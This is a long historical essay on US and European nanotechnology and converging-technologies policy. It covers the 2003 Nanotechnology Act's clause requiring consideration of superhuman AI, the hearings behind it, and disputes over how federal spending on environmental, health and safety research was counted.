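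The December 2003 workshop in the series, whose report Roco and Bainbridge edited, had a wider task that included assessing effects on society and possible risks. Converging technologies were one of its ten themes. The National Nanotechnology Initiative published the results in 2005 under the subtitle "Maximizing Benefit for Humanity". The participants admitted that they did not know whether cumulative effects "could lead to rapid changes", a modest version of Joy's question, but none of their nine representative recommendations proposed studying it. The risk research that they supported almost unanimously concerned exposure to nanoparticles. They also advised that research should rest mainly on proposals from individual scientists and "not be driven by a few specific top-down priorities". Scientists often give this advice, and it usually serves discovery well. However, scientists have little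 career incentive to show that a remote catastrophe won't happen, so a program that follows the advice will probably never study one.

### The European program and its limits

In June 2003, the European Commission's foresight staff reported on the American conferences and said the Commission planned an expert group to address the questions the conferences raised. The group of 25, led by Kristine Bruland, began work that December and delivered its report in July 2004. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, the group's rapporteur, wrote the report.

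Nordmann and his colleagues held that technologies converge only when people bring them together for a purpose, so someone always has to choose that purpose. They declined to endorse either "improving human performance" or "battlefield domination". They proposed that scientists, social researchers and other interested groups together choose many smaller goals, such as natural language processing, the treatment of obesity and intelligent homes. They called this approach Converging Technologies for the European Knowledge Society, or CTEKS.

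The group then set two limits. Research should aim at engineering *for* the mind and the body, such as devices that help people monitor their health, not engineering *of* them, such as implants that raise normal abilities. Europe should also keep "a strict line" between its own development of these technologies and military ambitions for them. The NNI's definition also excluded things, but its officials left the excluded question unexamined, while the European group examined what it advised Europe not to pursue.

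The group also described a gradual loss of control, without runaway machines. Converging technologies would become an invisible infrastructure, and the better it worked, the less people would notice their dependence on it. Some people would expect a technological fix for every problem, a complacency the group thought "could be dangerous in the extreme". Unusually for a promotional report, the group admitted that the kind of engineering it preferred had the same flaw as the kind it rejected. With either kind, Nordmann wrote, people might gradually hand over their "freedom and responsibility" to machines that act on their behalf.

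The report was still promotional. The group wanted converging technologies to become a research priority in their own right and to serve the Lisbon Agenda, the European Union's plan for economic competitiveness. It recommended a permanent observatory to monitor the research, wider ethical review of proposals, and social scientists working alongside the engineers. It argued, in part, that if the process took public concerns into account, researchers and investors could proceed "without fear of finding their work over-regulated or rejected". None of the proposed bodies would have had the power to stop a project, except perhaps the ethical reviewers.

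Many Europeans read the report mainly as a reply to Washington. *Of Visions, Dreams and Nightmares*, by Coenen, Rader and Fleischer, covered the Brussels conference of September 2004 that opened the public discussion. Richard Jones, the physicist who had doubted Drexler's designs, spoke at a later meeting in London. In *Converging technologies in Europe and the USA*, on his blog Soft Machines, he wrote that he was struck by how much the debate there was about Europe setting itself apart from the United States. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of a later EU project on converging technologies, people came to see CTEKS as the official European approach, and it inspired further research. But some of the Commission staff who shaped the European debate had ideas largely unconnected to CTEKS. Converging technologies were not among the main themes of the EU's next research program, which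 began in 2007, so the cautious version did no better than the enthusiastic one at winning its own budget.

### A council with nothing to promote

President George W. Bush created the President's Council on Bioethics on November 28, 2001, less than a week before the converging technologies workshop. Leon Kass, a physician and ethicist, chaired it. The Council had no research program to defend, so its members were free to conclude that some research should wait. Officials at the National Science Foundation could hardly have recommended a moratorium on their grantees' work. In 2002 the whole Council opposed cloning to produce children, and a majority of ten recommended a four-year moratorium on cloning human embryos for research.

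In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the Council covered much the same ground as Roco and Bainbridge. It discussed drugs and genetic techniques that might give people better children, superior performance, longer lives or happier moods. Its members considered safety, fairness and freedom, but they worried most that enhancement might work exactly as promised. They suggested that an athlete who wins by using a drug may no longer really own the achievement. The Council was questioning whether the promised results were desirable, which the workshops had little reason to do.

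The Council's independence had limits too. It could only advise, and Congress did not enact the moratorium. It also depended on the president. When the White House replaced the biologist Elizabeth Blackburn in 2004, she said it was because she disagreed with the Council's direction. President Obama's administration dissolved the Council in 2009. The Council was free to examine Joy's question about extinction because it was outside the promotion programs, but Kass and his colleagues hardly did so. They worried mainly about what technology might do to the meaning of human lives.

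### The case against speculative ethics

By the middle of the decade, philosophers were writing a good deal about immortality, mind uploading and enhanced humans. Nordmann criticized this work in "If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics", published in *NanoEthics* in 2007. He objected to arguments that begin with an "if", such as the possibility that nanotechnology will one day let people live for centuries, and continue with a "then", such as the claim that society must decide now who will get the treatment. The future in the "if" is remote and perhaps impossible, but in the "then" it is presented as a reason to act now, so that in Nordmann's phrase "the imagined future overwhelms the present".

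The chance of a feared consequence is the chance that the technology arrives multiplied by the chance that the consequence would then follow. Suppose that mind uploading has a 1 in 100 chance of arriving this century and would cause a social crisis half the time. The chance of a crisis is then 1 in 200, but people who argue only about the consequences make the error of talking as if it were 1 in 2.

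Nordmann added that ethical concern is a scarce resource, so ethicists who spend time on the rights of uploaded minds have less time for technologies that are already changing people's lives. He was right to criticize opponents of enhancement as well as enthusiasts, because a critic who debates whether uploading would be wise partly concedes that it is coming.

His complaint also applies to his own committee's 2004 report, which warns that "once all of us are living continuously" among ambient computing and smart materials, society "will be confronted with" deep changes in how people understand themselves. The word "once" assumes that this future will arrive, just as the slide from "if" to "then" does. It was a good guess, though, since much of Europe was carrying smartphones within ten years.

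Rebecca Roache replied in the same journal in 2008 with "Ethics, Speculation, and Values", arguing that a rule against speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of ethicists' most important work. She thought it was a distraction to ask whether an issue is current or speculative, and that people should focus on whatever matters most, which will sometimes be a possible future. Her reply adds a third factor to the calculation above, the amount at stake, which can make up for a small probability if it is large enough.

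Roache's reply is right in principle but hard to apply, because with extinction the third factor outweighs the others. About eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, more than from many hazards that agencies already regulate. At one in a billion, it is eight. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart for a machine that does not exist. An agency that simply multiplied probability by deaths would let whoever imagined the largest disaster set its priorities. This is the best reason to take Nordmann's point about scarcity seriously.

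Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher who directed the technology assessment office of the German parliament, took a position between the two in 2010. In "From Speculative Nanoethics to Explorative Philosophy of Nanotechnology", he accepted much of the criticism of ethicists who claimed to tell people what to do about remote developments. But he thought that reflecting on such developments could clarify what a vision assumes and what its words mean, and so prepare for ethical advice that might become necessary later. This division of labor is sensible, but it could let an agency avoid acting on a catastrophic concern. If officials classify the concern as "exploration", it may stay there long after the evidence has changed, because philosophers exploring a vision have no particular reason to notice new laboratory results.

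Together, these arguments justify a promotion program in not writing rules for immortal people, and in declining to fund another study of the ethics of uploading when nobody has established that uploading is possible. They do not justify refusing to check whether a technology is possible, which usually takes little work. The National Research Council's committee, for example, examined Drexler's calculations as a side question in a review that Congress had already ordered. The arguments are weakest for irreversible harms. An agency can wait for the first evidence that an enhancement drug is unfair and then correct the unfairness, but waiting is no use if the first evidence of a runaway replicator is that one is already spreading.

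Nordmann's argument applies to promises at least as strongly as to threats. Roco and Bainbridge used possible futures to ask for money in the present, and they left the "if" out of their list. An official who cites the critique of speculation to dismiss Joy would have to dismiss the twenty promised gains too. If a government workshop can properly consider visionary goals ten or more years away, it can also consider dangers at the same distance.

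The speculators and their critics both had trouble telling near futures from remote ones. Roco and Bainbridge's horizon of ten to twenty years ended in 2022 without brain interfaces in factories. Neuralink put its first implant into a person in January 2024, and the patient, a paralyzed man, used it to move a cursor and play chess. The European group had offered natural language processing as an example of a modest and manageable goal, but that field produced the large language models behind today's most serious arguments about losing control of a technology.

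## The law that told a nanotechnology program to consider superhuman AI

In December 2003, the month Nordmann and his European colleagues began work, President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. The Act requires the NNI to ensure that people consider "societal concerns", including "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity", while they develop nanotechnology. It is probably one of the earliest laws anywhere to mention machines smarter than people. The phrase goes back to a question a congressman asked at a hearing eight months earlier.

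### Four witnesses and an unexpected question

The House bill that Sherwood Boehlert and Michael Honda introduced in February 2003 required only that the program address "societal and ethical concerns" as the technology developed, and did not mention AI. On April 9 the committee that Boehlert chaired held a hearing on those concerns. *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (House Committee on Science, 2003), the hearing transcript, includes a staff briefing that cites Joy's essay and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), in which intelligent nanoscale robots threaten humanity. Boehlert, a New York Republican, told the witnesses that he did not share the fear of grey goo.

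Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had written two books about intelligent machines, took Joy's fears more seriously than any other witness but rejected his remedy. In written testimony, he linked nanotechnology to AI in two ways. Molecular circuits would give computers more power than a human brain, and robots the size of blood cells could scan a brain from inside so that engineers could copy its methods. He acknowledged Joy's worry about robots smarter than people, asking "who's to say that we can count on them to remain reliably friendly". But he expected people to merge with their machines, and he thought a ban on nanotechnology would drive it underground. He proposed giving up only the most dangerous technologies, such as replicators that could survive in the wild, and spending much more on defenses. He also wanted 3 to 5 percent of the nanotechnology budget to go to ethical, legal and social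 research.

Kurzweil took comfort from computer viruses, another kind of self-replicating threat, because defenses had kept up with them without regulation. Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, answered that a computer virus stays inside computer systems, but the products of nanotechnology would enter bodies and the biosphere. Winner wanted research to start on a small scale so that people could undo any harm.

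Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, asked for the review of molecular manufacturing that Wu soon wrote into the bill. She argued that nobody could study the technology's implications properly until physicists had settled whether it was feasible. She thought deliberate abuse was the hardest danger to handle, and that an open, international research program that everyone could watch would be safer than delay.

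Vicki Colvin, a chemist who directed a center at Rice University on nanotechnology's biological and environmental effects, called nanorobots a distraction from the question of whether nanoparticles are toxic. She asked Congress to set aside 5 percent of the research money for studies of social, ethical and environmental effects, because scientists would not do this work unprompted. When the Environmental Protection Agency asked for proposals on uses of nanotechnology, it received more than a hundred, but a call for research on environmental harm, with smaller grants, drew only a handful. Colvin guessed that less than 1 percent of the nearly $1 billion in federal nanotechnology money went to such studies.

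Winner doubted that money for experts would be enough. He warned against a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act", arguing that ethicists who work closely with scientists tend to choose comfortable questions and that people in bioethics "rarely say 'no'". He proposed that small panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much like juries, hear the evidence and advise on policy.

Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, then called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe" and pointed out that the need to control the spread of nuclear weapons arose less than a decade after Einstein's letter to Roosevelt about nuclear explosions. He asked each witness how many years it would take for any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence beyond any known human's. Kurzweil said 26 years, or 2029. Colvin said 45. Peterson said 25 to 30 and was surprised that the question had come up. Winner said,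 "I hope never", and asked why the public should pay to create a successor to the human species.

Colvin later told another member that such developments were too distant to study accurately. She had a point, because researchers had little to measure in 2003. But she had just placed the arrival of superhuman intelligence within her students' expected lifetimes, and a change that large may need decades of preparation.

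### What the committee accepted and what it would not pay for

The committee met on May 1 to amend the bill. Sherman offered four amendments, two of them with Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat whose district included Rice. According to the House Committee on Science, three passed by voice vote:

- The program's research on societal concerns would cover "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence".
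- The National Academy of Sciences would study whether the country needed standards or strategies for safe nanotechnology.
- The program's annual report would show how much money went to research on societal and ethical concerns.

The fourth would have reserved at least 5 percent of the program's appropriations for that research. The committee rejected it, also by voice vote, so there is no list of who opposed it. The committee also rejected by voice vote a proposal for citizens' panels from Eddie Bernice Johnson, another Texas Democrat.

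The bill authorized $713 million for fiscal 2004, rising to $864 million for 2006. Five percent would have come to about $36 million in the first year and $118 million over the three years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that all the bill's outside advice and studies would cost about $700,000 a year. The committee accepted Sherman's concern when it cost almost nothing, but refused to take money from laboratories for it.

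One reasonable argument for refusing was that the field was too small to spend $36 million well in its first year. In 2001 the National Science Foundation had invited nanotechnology proposals on societal implications, received few and funded none. But the invitation was a weak test of demand, because societal studies were one of six optional extras in proposals aimed at physical scientists and engineers, and the review panels included no social scientists. Congress could also have started with a smaller share and raised it. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, objected more broadly, telling the April hearing that outside panels would add bureaucracy and give a platform to the people who had stirred up Europe against genetically modified crops.

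Sherman told The Hill, in *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003), that one of humanity's last significant choices might be whether an engineered organism or a silicon-based entity would replace it as the dominant species. He was more worried about the organism. Nobody knew whether programmers could make a computer "self-aware and ambitious", he said, while genetic engineers start with living material that is already both. Self-awareness was a poor test of the danger from computers, because a program could do great harm in pursuit of a goal without being aware of anything.

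In its report on the bill, the committee went further than the text it had adopted. It wanted forecasts of long-term developments and research on technologies that might create "entities with intelligence surpassing that of the average human today". It also expected the annual report to explain how the results of societal research had influenced the program's goals. This came closer than anything in the bill to giving that research some influence over the program, but committee reports, unlike statutes, do not bind agencies.

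### From the House bill to the Act

The Act's wording on AI is mostly narrower than Sherman's. His phrase "nonhuman intelligence" could mean any thinking machine or engineered organism, however limited. The Act's phrase covers only AI that exceeds human capacity, and only "the potential use of nanotechnology" in developing it. The Act also requires the program to ensure that concerns "are considered", which is easier than ensuring that they "will be addressed", as the House bill required. It is unclear who made these changes.

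Lawmakers also rewrote the study of safe nanotechnology that Sherman had proposed.

| | House Committee on Science, May 2003 | U.S. Congress, final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | "safe nanotechnology" | "responsible development of nanotechnology" |
| Timing | Within six years | Part of the first regular outside review |
| Self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices | Yes | Yes |
| Their release into natural environments | Yes | Yes |
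| Distribution of molecular manufacturing | Yes | No |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes |
| Defensive technologies | Yes | Yes |
| Changes to the human mind | "human brain extenders" | "enhancement of human intelligence" |
| Use of nanotechnology in developing AI | Yes | Yes |

Kurzweil's written testimony probably explains why the list includes encryption, which otherwise looks out of place. He described a safety scheme in which a replicator would have to get its building instructions, in encrypted form, from a central server instead of carrying them itself. He also wrote of nanorobots as "brain extenders", called repeatedly for "defensive technologies", and quoted a Foresight Institute guideline on restricting the distribution of molecular manufacturing. Sherman's list probably came from this testimony. If so, a witness who believed superhuman machines were coming within a generation helped shape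 the questions Congress put to the National Academy.

Lawmakers removed only one subject, the distribution of molecular manufacturing, meaning who should have access to it. That removal and the rewriting of Wu's study took the term "molecular manufacturing" out of both studies.

The new timing probably mattered more. The House committee had allowed six years for the safety study and suggested that separate expert panels might do such studies best. The Act instead made the study part of a general review of the NNI, due by June 10, 2005, about eighteen months after the signing. The reviewers also had to assess the program's technical results, management, funding and success in moving products to industry.

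### A duty to hurry and a duty to consider

Erik Fisher, a policy researcher, and Roop Mahajan, a mechanical engineer, both at the University of Colorado, published a careful early analysis of the Act in 2006. *Contradictory intent?* sorts the eleven activities that the Act requires of the program. Seven concern science, training and facilities. Three concern economic leadership, including "accelerating the deployment and application" of nanotechnology in the private sector. Only one concerns society, and it contains the AI clause. Fisher and Mahajan argued that Congress had apparently ordered the program both to move quickly and to reflect, which they called an inherent contradiction.

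The duties to accelerate nanotechnology and to consider superhuman AI do not quite contradict each other. An agency can hurry a new sunscreen to market while it studies superhuman AI. The duties conflict only when the study gives a reason to slow down, and Congress provided no rule for that case. It is also much easier to tell whether an agency has accelerated something than whether it has considered something. Officials can count companies, patents and products, but a single workshop might satisfy a duty to consider.

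The Act lists four means of carrying out the duty. Fisher and Mahajan thought that they ran from weak to strong:

- The program must fund research that identifies societal concerns, and publish the results. They expected this to change little by itself, because engineers do not usually look for outside reasons to slow their own work.
- Nanotechnology research centers must include activities on societal concerns. A center could meet this requirement with a seminar down the hall that had no connection to its laboratory work.
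- The program must integrate societal research with technical research "insofar as possible". They considered this a radical step, since they knew of no federal technology program that had let social research shape the technical work itself.
- The program must bring in the public through events such as citizens' panels, "as appropriate". Winner's idea, which the House committee had rejected as a requirement, thus returned as an option.

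The stronger provisions include the qualifiers "insofar as possible" and "as appropriate", which let the agencies decide how much to do. Fisher and Mahajan also pointed out that "considered" does not specify who does the considering, how, for what purpose or with what authority. The Act thus allowed societal researchers to influence engineers who chose to listen, but gave them no power to stop or redirect a project.

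Fisher and Mahajan offered two readings of the AI clause. On the generous reading, Congress was being cautious and thought the danger, though very uncertain, was so serious that researchers should keep it in mind while they built the tools that might cause it. On the cynical reading, the clause was an empty concession to popular fears that Congress thought irrational, meant to lull worried people into complacency. They cited the defeat of the 5 percent set-aside as evidence for the cynical reading, but they also cited contrary evidence from John Marburger, the President's science adviser. He called the Act's societal provisions "heavy machinery" and saw them as a sign of extraordinary interest within Congress.

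The two readings probably fit different people. Sherman raised superhuman intelligence unprompted, offered the amendment and tried to get money for it, so he probably wanted to do more than reassure the public. Some of his colleagues did see the societal research partly as reassurance. Nick Smith, a Michigan Republican who chaired the research subcommittee, wrote in his statement for the April hearing that the research would help limit the influence of groups that portrayed nanotechnology as too dangerous. The committee's report predicted that careful study of the implications would increase public acceptance of the resulting products. Members who thought this way had no reason to oppose a phrase about AI and little reason to check later whether anyone had acted on it.

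### What happened to the study and the clause

The National Research Council answered Congress in a chapter of its 2006 review. It defined responsible development as balancing efforts to increase a technology's benefits against efforts to reduce its harms. The committee wrote that its analysis "focused on current EHS research", meaning research on environmental, health and safety effects. It also said it was important to inform and involve the public on ethical and social questions.

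Particle toxicity was not among the six subjects Congress had listed. Congress had written "including, but not limited to" before the list, so the committee was free to add toxicity, and it had good reasons to, because some animal studies had found harm and there was very little data. But the chapter existed because Congress had asked about self-replicating machines and AI, and the committee made toxicity its main subject instead.

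The same committee had gone further than Congress asked on its other assignment, self-assembly. Several things may explain the difference. Drexler had published calculations on molecular manufacturing that experts could check, while in 2005 no comparable body of work linked nanotechnology to superhuman AI. There were also toxicology studies to review, and agencies were waiting for advice on toxicology. These are reasonable grounds for answering the AI question briefly, but not for leaving it unanswered.

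The study was done only once, but the duty to consider superhuman AI is permanent. Congress required a central body, the National Science and Technology Council, to identify research areas that the agencies were neglecting and "address such research areas", but the Council had no research money of its own to spend on them.

The NNI appears never to have had a program on AI that exceeds human capacity, and its strategic plans do not appear to have given any agency the task. It is hard to rule out that someone used a nanotechnology grant to study the subject, because the Act requires the annual report to show total spending on societal activities but not separate spending on AI. The NNI's "societal dimensions" category covered environmental and health research, education, and the broad social, economic, ethical and legal implications of nanotechnology. A project on superhuman AI could have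 fitted under the last of these, but nothing required one.

The neighboring phrase about "enhancing human intelligence" had more effect. In 2008 a center at Arizona State University, which the National Science Foundation had funded to study nanotechnology's place in society, helped organize citizens' panels around the country on human enhancement. The project combined Winner's proposal with part of Sherman's concern, five years after the hearing.

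Intelligent machines eventually entered the NNI's plans, but as a goal rather than a risk. In October 2015 the White House announced a nanotechnology "grand challenge" to create a computer that could learn from data, solve unfamiliar problems and use as little energy as the human brain. An official who took the clause seriously might have asked then what would follow if such computers became more capable than people. That question was well within the program's scope, because the NNI defines nanotechnology by size and the transistors in modern computer chips are small enough to qualify. The clause therefore arguably applies to the AI systems that now run on those chips. Kurzweil was right that nanoscale circuits would matter to AI, although engineers did not need to scan a brain from inside to make rapid progress.

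The clause was still in the Act at the end of 2022, although Congress had by then amended other parts, such as lengthening the interval between outside reviews from three years to four. Congress does not appear to have repealed the clause since, despite the science advisers' recommendation in 2023. The Act's specific funding authorizations ended with fiscal 2008, but the duty has no end date. The NNI therefore still seems to be legally required, more than twenty years later, to ensure that people consider superhuman AI.

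In 2003, Sherman complained to The Hill that Einstein's warning gave the country only about six years before it used nuclear weapons, and said that today's scientists owed the public more notice than that. He kept returning to the subject. In June 2008, as chair of a House subcommittee on nonproliferation, he held a hearing on whether genetics and other technologies for modifying humans would lead to sensible international regulation or a new kind of arms race. In June 2026, 23 years after his complaint to The Hill, he offered further amendments and gave a speech about AI.

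## How catastrophic risk became toxicology, and how the money was counted

The NNI's agencies did fund environmental, health and safety (EHS) research, which studied the harm that engineered particles such as carbon nanotubes or nanoscale silver might do to people and wildlife. From about 2003, when agency staff began meeting informally as a working group on the subject, "nanotechnology risk" in Washington meant this kind of harm and little else. Toxicity had replaced the catastrophe that Joy and others had warned about.

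### A hazard that laboratories could measure

Toxicologists already had methods for studying particles. In the 1990s they had found that inhaling fine particles could do more damage than studies of larger ones had suggested, so they asked about the particles that companies were starting to make deliberately. The National Research Council described two early experiments in its 2006 review. One team put three kinds of carbon nanotubes into the windpipes of mice, and another put nanotubes into rats. Both compared the effects with those of quartz dust, a known cause of lung damage, and of a milder powder. Each team concluded that the nanotubes had toxic effects unlike those of ordinary soot-like particles.

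Skeptics had good reasons to question such results. The material in the rat study was 30 to 40 percent plain carbon and about 10 percent nickel and cobalt, so impurities might have caused some of the damage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology and Environmental, Health, and Safety* (2011), a German institute that ran four kinds of tests on nanotubes found no toxicity in three, and traced the apparent toxicity in the fourth to a reaction between the nanotubes and the test chemicals. Researchers could investigate these doubts with a cleaner sample or a better test, but they could not run such experiments on replicators because none existed.

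Regulators preferred to focus on toxicity for similar reasons. In *Settling into the midstream*, a review of nearly ninety papers on nanotechnology and governance, Bosso (2016) argued that the new materials reached a market already governed by decades-old chemical laws, which shaped what officials saw as the problem. Officials knew which questions to ask about worker exposure or water pollution. Runaway replicators belonged to a distant future, and Bosso thought neither citizens nor political systems are well equipped to plan that far ahead.

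Insurers could also write policies against toxic harm, but nobody can insure against the loss of the biosphere. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, published a report on nanotechnology's unknowns in 2004. Some scientists thought that certain nanotubes resembled asbestos fibers, and insurers already knew from asbestos how much claims from sick workers could cost.

Even the sharpest critics turned their attention to nanoparticles. The ETC Group, a campaign group, called for a moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials because of reports that nanoparticles were contaminating living organisms. Friends of the Earth wanted sunscreens and cosmetics containing them withdrawn from sale. By April 2008 one inventory listed 609 consumer products that manufacturers or others described as using nanomaterials, so campaigners could name a product and ask a shop to stop selling it.

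Businesses had the most to gain from toxicology research because, unlike research on replicators, it could help them sell a particle by showing that it was safe. Many feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food, and in a 2006 survey of nanotechnology business leaders, 97 percent thought it important for the government to address possible health and environmental effects. The NanoBusiness Alliance, whose leaders had complained to Senate staff about the study of molecular manufacturing, later supported spending about 10 percent of the NNI's budget on environmental, health, and safety research. Phillip Bond, a Commerce Department official who championed the NNI, said in 2003 that addressing societal and ethical issues was "essential for speeding technology adoption".

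Later accounts of the field's history treated the older fear of catastrophe as part of the newer concern about toxicity. The National Research Council's *A Research Strategy for Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects of Engineered Nanomaterials* (2012) lists Joy's essay, alongside the work of the ETC Group and Swiss Re, among the early reports that questioned the safety of nanotechnology products. Joy was worried mainly about human extinction and very little about products.

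The NNI had good reason to spend most of its risk money on toxicity, since workers were already handling these materials, but less reason to spend nothing on the older question of catastrophic risk. One percent of the 2010 EHS budget, about $900,000, would have paid a few chemists to follow up the questions about positioned chemistry that the 2006 committee had left open.

### How much was the NNI spending on risk?

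In March 2005 the agencies planned to spend $38.5 million on EHS research in fiscal 2006, or 3.7 percent of the $1.054 billion then planned for the NNI. They later reported spending $37.7 million. By then the NNI's total had grown to about $1.35 billion, so the share was 2.8 percent.

These figures covered research whose "primary purpose" was to understand and address risks to health and the environment. The President's science advisers had defined such risks as those from exposure to nanotechnology products, including "nanotechnology-based devices". Read literally, the definition would cover a self-replicating machine, but nobody seems to have applied it to one.

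In 2007 the White House budget office asked the agencies a looser question, which was how much they had spent in 2006 on research related to any of five categories of EHS need. The total was about $67 million. In February 2008 the NNI published a research strategy that listed 246 such projects, worth $68 million.

Andrew Maynard, a physicist who had co-chaired the NNI's working group on these risks, checked the list. By then he was chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which a Washington research center and a charitable foundation had launched in 2005. Maynard (2008) told a House committee, in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, that he had used published abstracts to grade each project as highly, substantially, somewhat or marginally relevant to risk. He graded only 62 of the 246 as highly relevant, and those had cost about $13 million.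 He thought the NNI was right to list the others, but he called it "highly misleading" to give one total without grading the projects.

The gap is so large because many projects serve two purposes. A better instrument for measuring particles helps both toxicologists and engineers who design products. A count of all projects relevant to risk would include its full funding, while a count of only those aimed at risk might include none. Instruments and measurement made up $27 million of the $67 million. Only $1 million went to assessing how much people and the environment are exposed to these materials, although the President's advisers had said in 2005 that hazards from workplace exposure should come first.

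Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (2008), checked the stricter official figure in *Nanotechnology: Better Guidance Is Needed*. They examined 119 projects that five agencies had reported as mainly about EHS risks and found that 22 of them, worth about $7 million, were not. Many of the 22 used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards, which does not show whether nanomaterials are dangerous. The auditors blamed the reporting system more than the officials, who had no suitable category for such projects and had picked the closest one. They also found relevant research that the official total left out.

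| Who counted, for fiscal 2006 | What counted | Amount | Share of NNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies, in the 2007 survey | Any relevance to EHS needs | $67–68 million | 5.0% |
| Agencies, in the regular budget | Primary purpose is EHS risk | $37.7 million | 2.8% |
| Government Accountability Office | The same, without the 22 projects | About $30 million | 2.2% |
| Maynard, wider inventory | Highly relevant to risk | $20.4 million | 1.5% |
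| Maynard, NNI's own list | Highly relevant to risk | $12.8 million | 0.9% |

Maynard had a stake in a low number because his organization was pressing for more risk research, but he published his data project by project, so anyone could dispute a grade. In his wider inventory, the highly relevant and "substantially relevant" projects together came to $37.8 million, almost exactly the $37.7 million the agencies had first reported. The match is probably partly luck, since the two lists differ. Still, $37.7 million looks like a fair figure for work with a serious bearing on risk, though too high for work aimed directly at it. The $68 million is much harder to defend as spending on risk.

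Whether the United States led in risk research also depended on how the spending was counted. John Marburger, the President's science adviser, said that the United States led the world in research on nanotechnology's health and safety by an even larger margin than in nanotechnology development. When Maynard applied his grading to European projects, he found $23.6 million of highly relevant research, nearly twice what he had found on the NNI's list.

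Nobody in this dispute questioned its focus on toxicology. The critics wanted more toxicology and better records of it, and no count of the money had a category for self-replicating devices.

### The Council's review and the NNI's reply

The working group behind the NNI's 2008 strategy identified 75 research needs in 2006 and cut them to 25 in 2007. The coordination office then asked the National Research Council to review the strategy, and the Council released its findings on December 10, 2008.

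The reviewers praised the cooperation among 18 agencies and thought it would probably prevent duplicated research. But they concluded that the document "does not describe a strategy for nano-risk research". It lacked clear objectives, a full assessment of what scientists already knew, a way to measure progress and a cost estimate. The reviewers also suspected that the agencies had built the document around projects they were already funding, and wrote that agencies "may have a vested interest in justifying the value of current efforts".

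The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Panel Blasts Federal Nanotech Risk Research Strategy* welcomed the findings. David Rejeski, who directed the project, said the Bush administration's delay had "gambled with public health and safety". A few months earlier, however, the Government Accountability Office had called the agencies' process for setting priorities reasonable and their coordination generally effective. The two verdicts are compatible because the auditors mainly examined whether the agencies were meeting, sharing work and setting priorities sensibly, while the Council examined whether anyone could use the resulting document to decide what to do next.

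The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office answered for the NNI on January 5, 2009, in *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review*. The office mainly argued that it had written a strategy, not a strategic plan, because Congress gives money and authority to the separate agencies, and timetables and milestones were theirs to set. It also accused the reviewers of five broad factual errors and asked them to reconsider any conclusions based on those errors.

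Some of the complaints were fair. The working group's 2006 document had discussed the state of the science, and the NNI had held a public meeting and taken comments, although the reviewers had written of "essentially no stakeholder input" from outside the government. A claim that agencies had counted hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of microscope research as EHS work was wrong if, as the office said, the entire instruments category came to $26.6 million. The National Research Council corrected several details in the final text of its *Review of the Federal Strategy for Nanotechnology*, including the number of agencies that reported nanotechnology budgets, but did not change its verdict.

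The more important disagreement was about authority. The Council noted that the working group had no more power over the agencies' spending than the NNI itself. The reviewers pointed to a pending bill, which they described as an interim step, that would have made someone within the NNI accountable for EHS research. The office objected that this was outside the review's terms, and added that lines of accountability were already clear because the director of the White House science office was ultimately responsible for all federal research. That answer is weak, because an official who oversees all federal science is unlikely to notice that exposure studies got $1 million, and is also responsible for promoting nanotechnology.

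The office did find a real puzzle in the review, which was why a conflict that the reviewers called a "false dichotomy" should justify a separate authority. It said the reviewers raised the conflict between promoting and regulating nanotechnology three times and dismissed it with that phrase each time. One possible answer is that the two goals are compatible in principle, because buyers will trust a safer product, but the people who control the funding may still neglect one of them.

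On February 13 the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office issued a shorter public statement, *Statement in Response to NRC Report* (2009). In it, the office repeated the disagreement but promised to work with others on "a clear implementation plan".

### The Council's call for separate authority

The Environmental Protection Agency then asked the Council to write the kind of strategy that the NNI had not. In its 2012 report, the committee took a firmer line on the NNI's two roles, arguing that promoting nanotechnology and identifying its risks could conflict and that combining them was hindering risk research. The committee wanted different people to hold the management and budget authority for each role. It also wanted EHS research to continue at about $120 million a year, with a modest addition for shared tools and data. In its second report, in 2013, the committee found uneven progress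 and again called for someone with real authority over the research. Maynard was a member of the committee, so its conclusions are not wholly independent support for his earlier criticism.

The NNI acted on some of the advice. Its next strategy, from 2011, drew on workshops and outside comment, and gave agencies criteria for choosing which materials to study first. The Government Accountability Office reviewed the subject again in 2012 and sent a questionnaire to 223 people outside the federal government. Most of the 138 who replied rated the new strategy somewhat or very effective, but the auditors found that it still lacked targets, deadlines and adequate cost estimates.

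The auditors also found that agencies still had no detailed guidance on what to count, although the auditors had recommended better guidance in 2008. It was unclear whether risk was the main subject of 18 percent of the 2010 projects they reviewed, the same share as in 2006 (22 of 119).

Proposals to move money or power failed. The 2008 House bill would have put one coordinator in charge of EHS planning and reserved at least 10 percent of the NNI's budget for EHS research. The President's advisers opposed fixed percentages as arbitrary, and their co-chair, Floyd Kvamme, warned that raising funding too fast does not produce an equal increase in good research. That worry was reasonable, but it does not apply to appointing a coordinator. Three Congresses considered bills to renew the 2003 Act, but none of the bills became law, and nobody separated the two roles.

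### What the absence of a disaster shows

The NNI's defenders can point to the growth of EHS research. The reported EHS budget rose from $34.8 million in fiscal 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010, and its share of the NNI passed 5 percent. Vicki Colvin had asked Congress in 2003 to set aside that share for a wider group of subjects. Scientists around the world published 791 papers on EHS in 2009, up from 179 in 2005. The Council's 2012 committee thought that perhaps no other emerging technology had received as much analysis of its possible consequences before it was widely sold.

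| Fiscal year | Reported EHS spending | Share of NNI |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $37.7 million | 2.8% |
| 2007 | $48.3 million | 3.4% |
| 2008 | $67.9 million | 4.4% |
| 2009, without stimulus money | $74.5 million | 4.4% |
| 2010 | $91.6 million | 5.1% |
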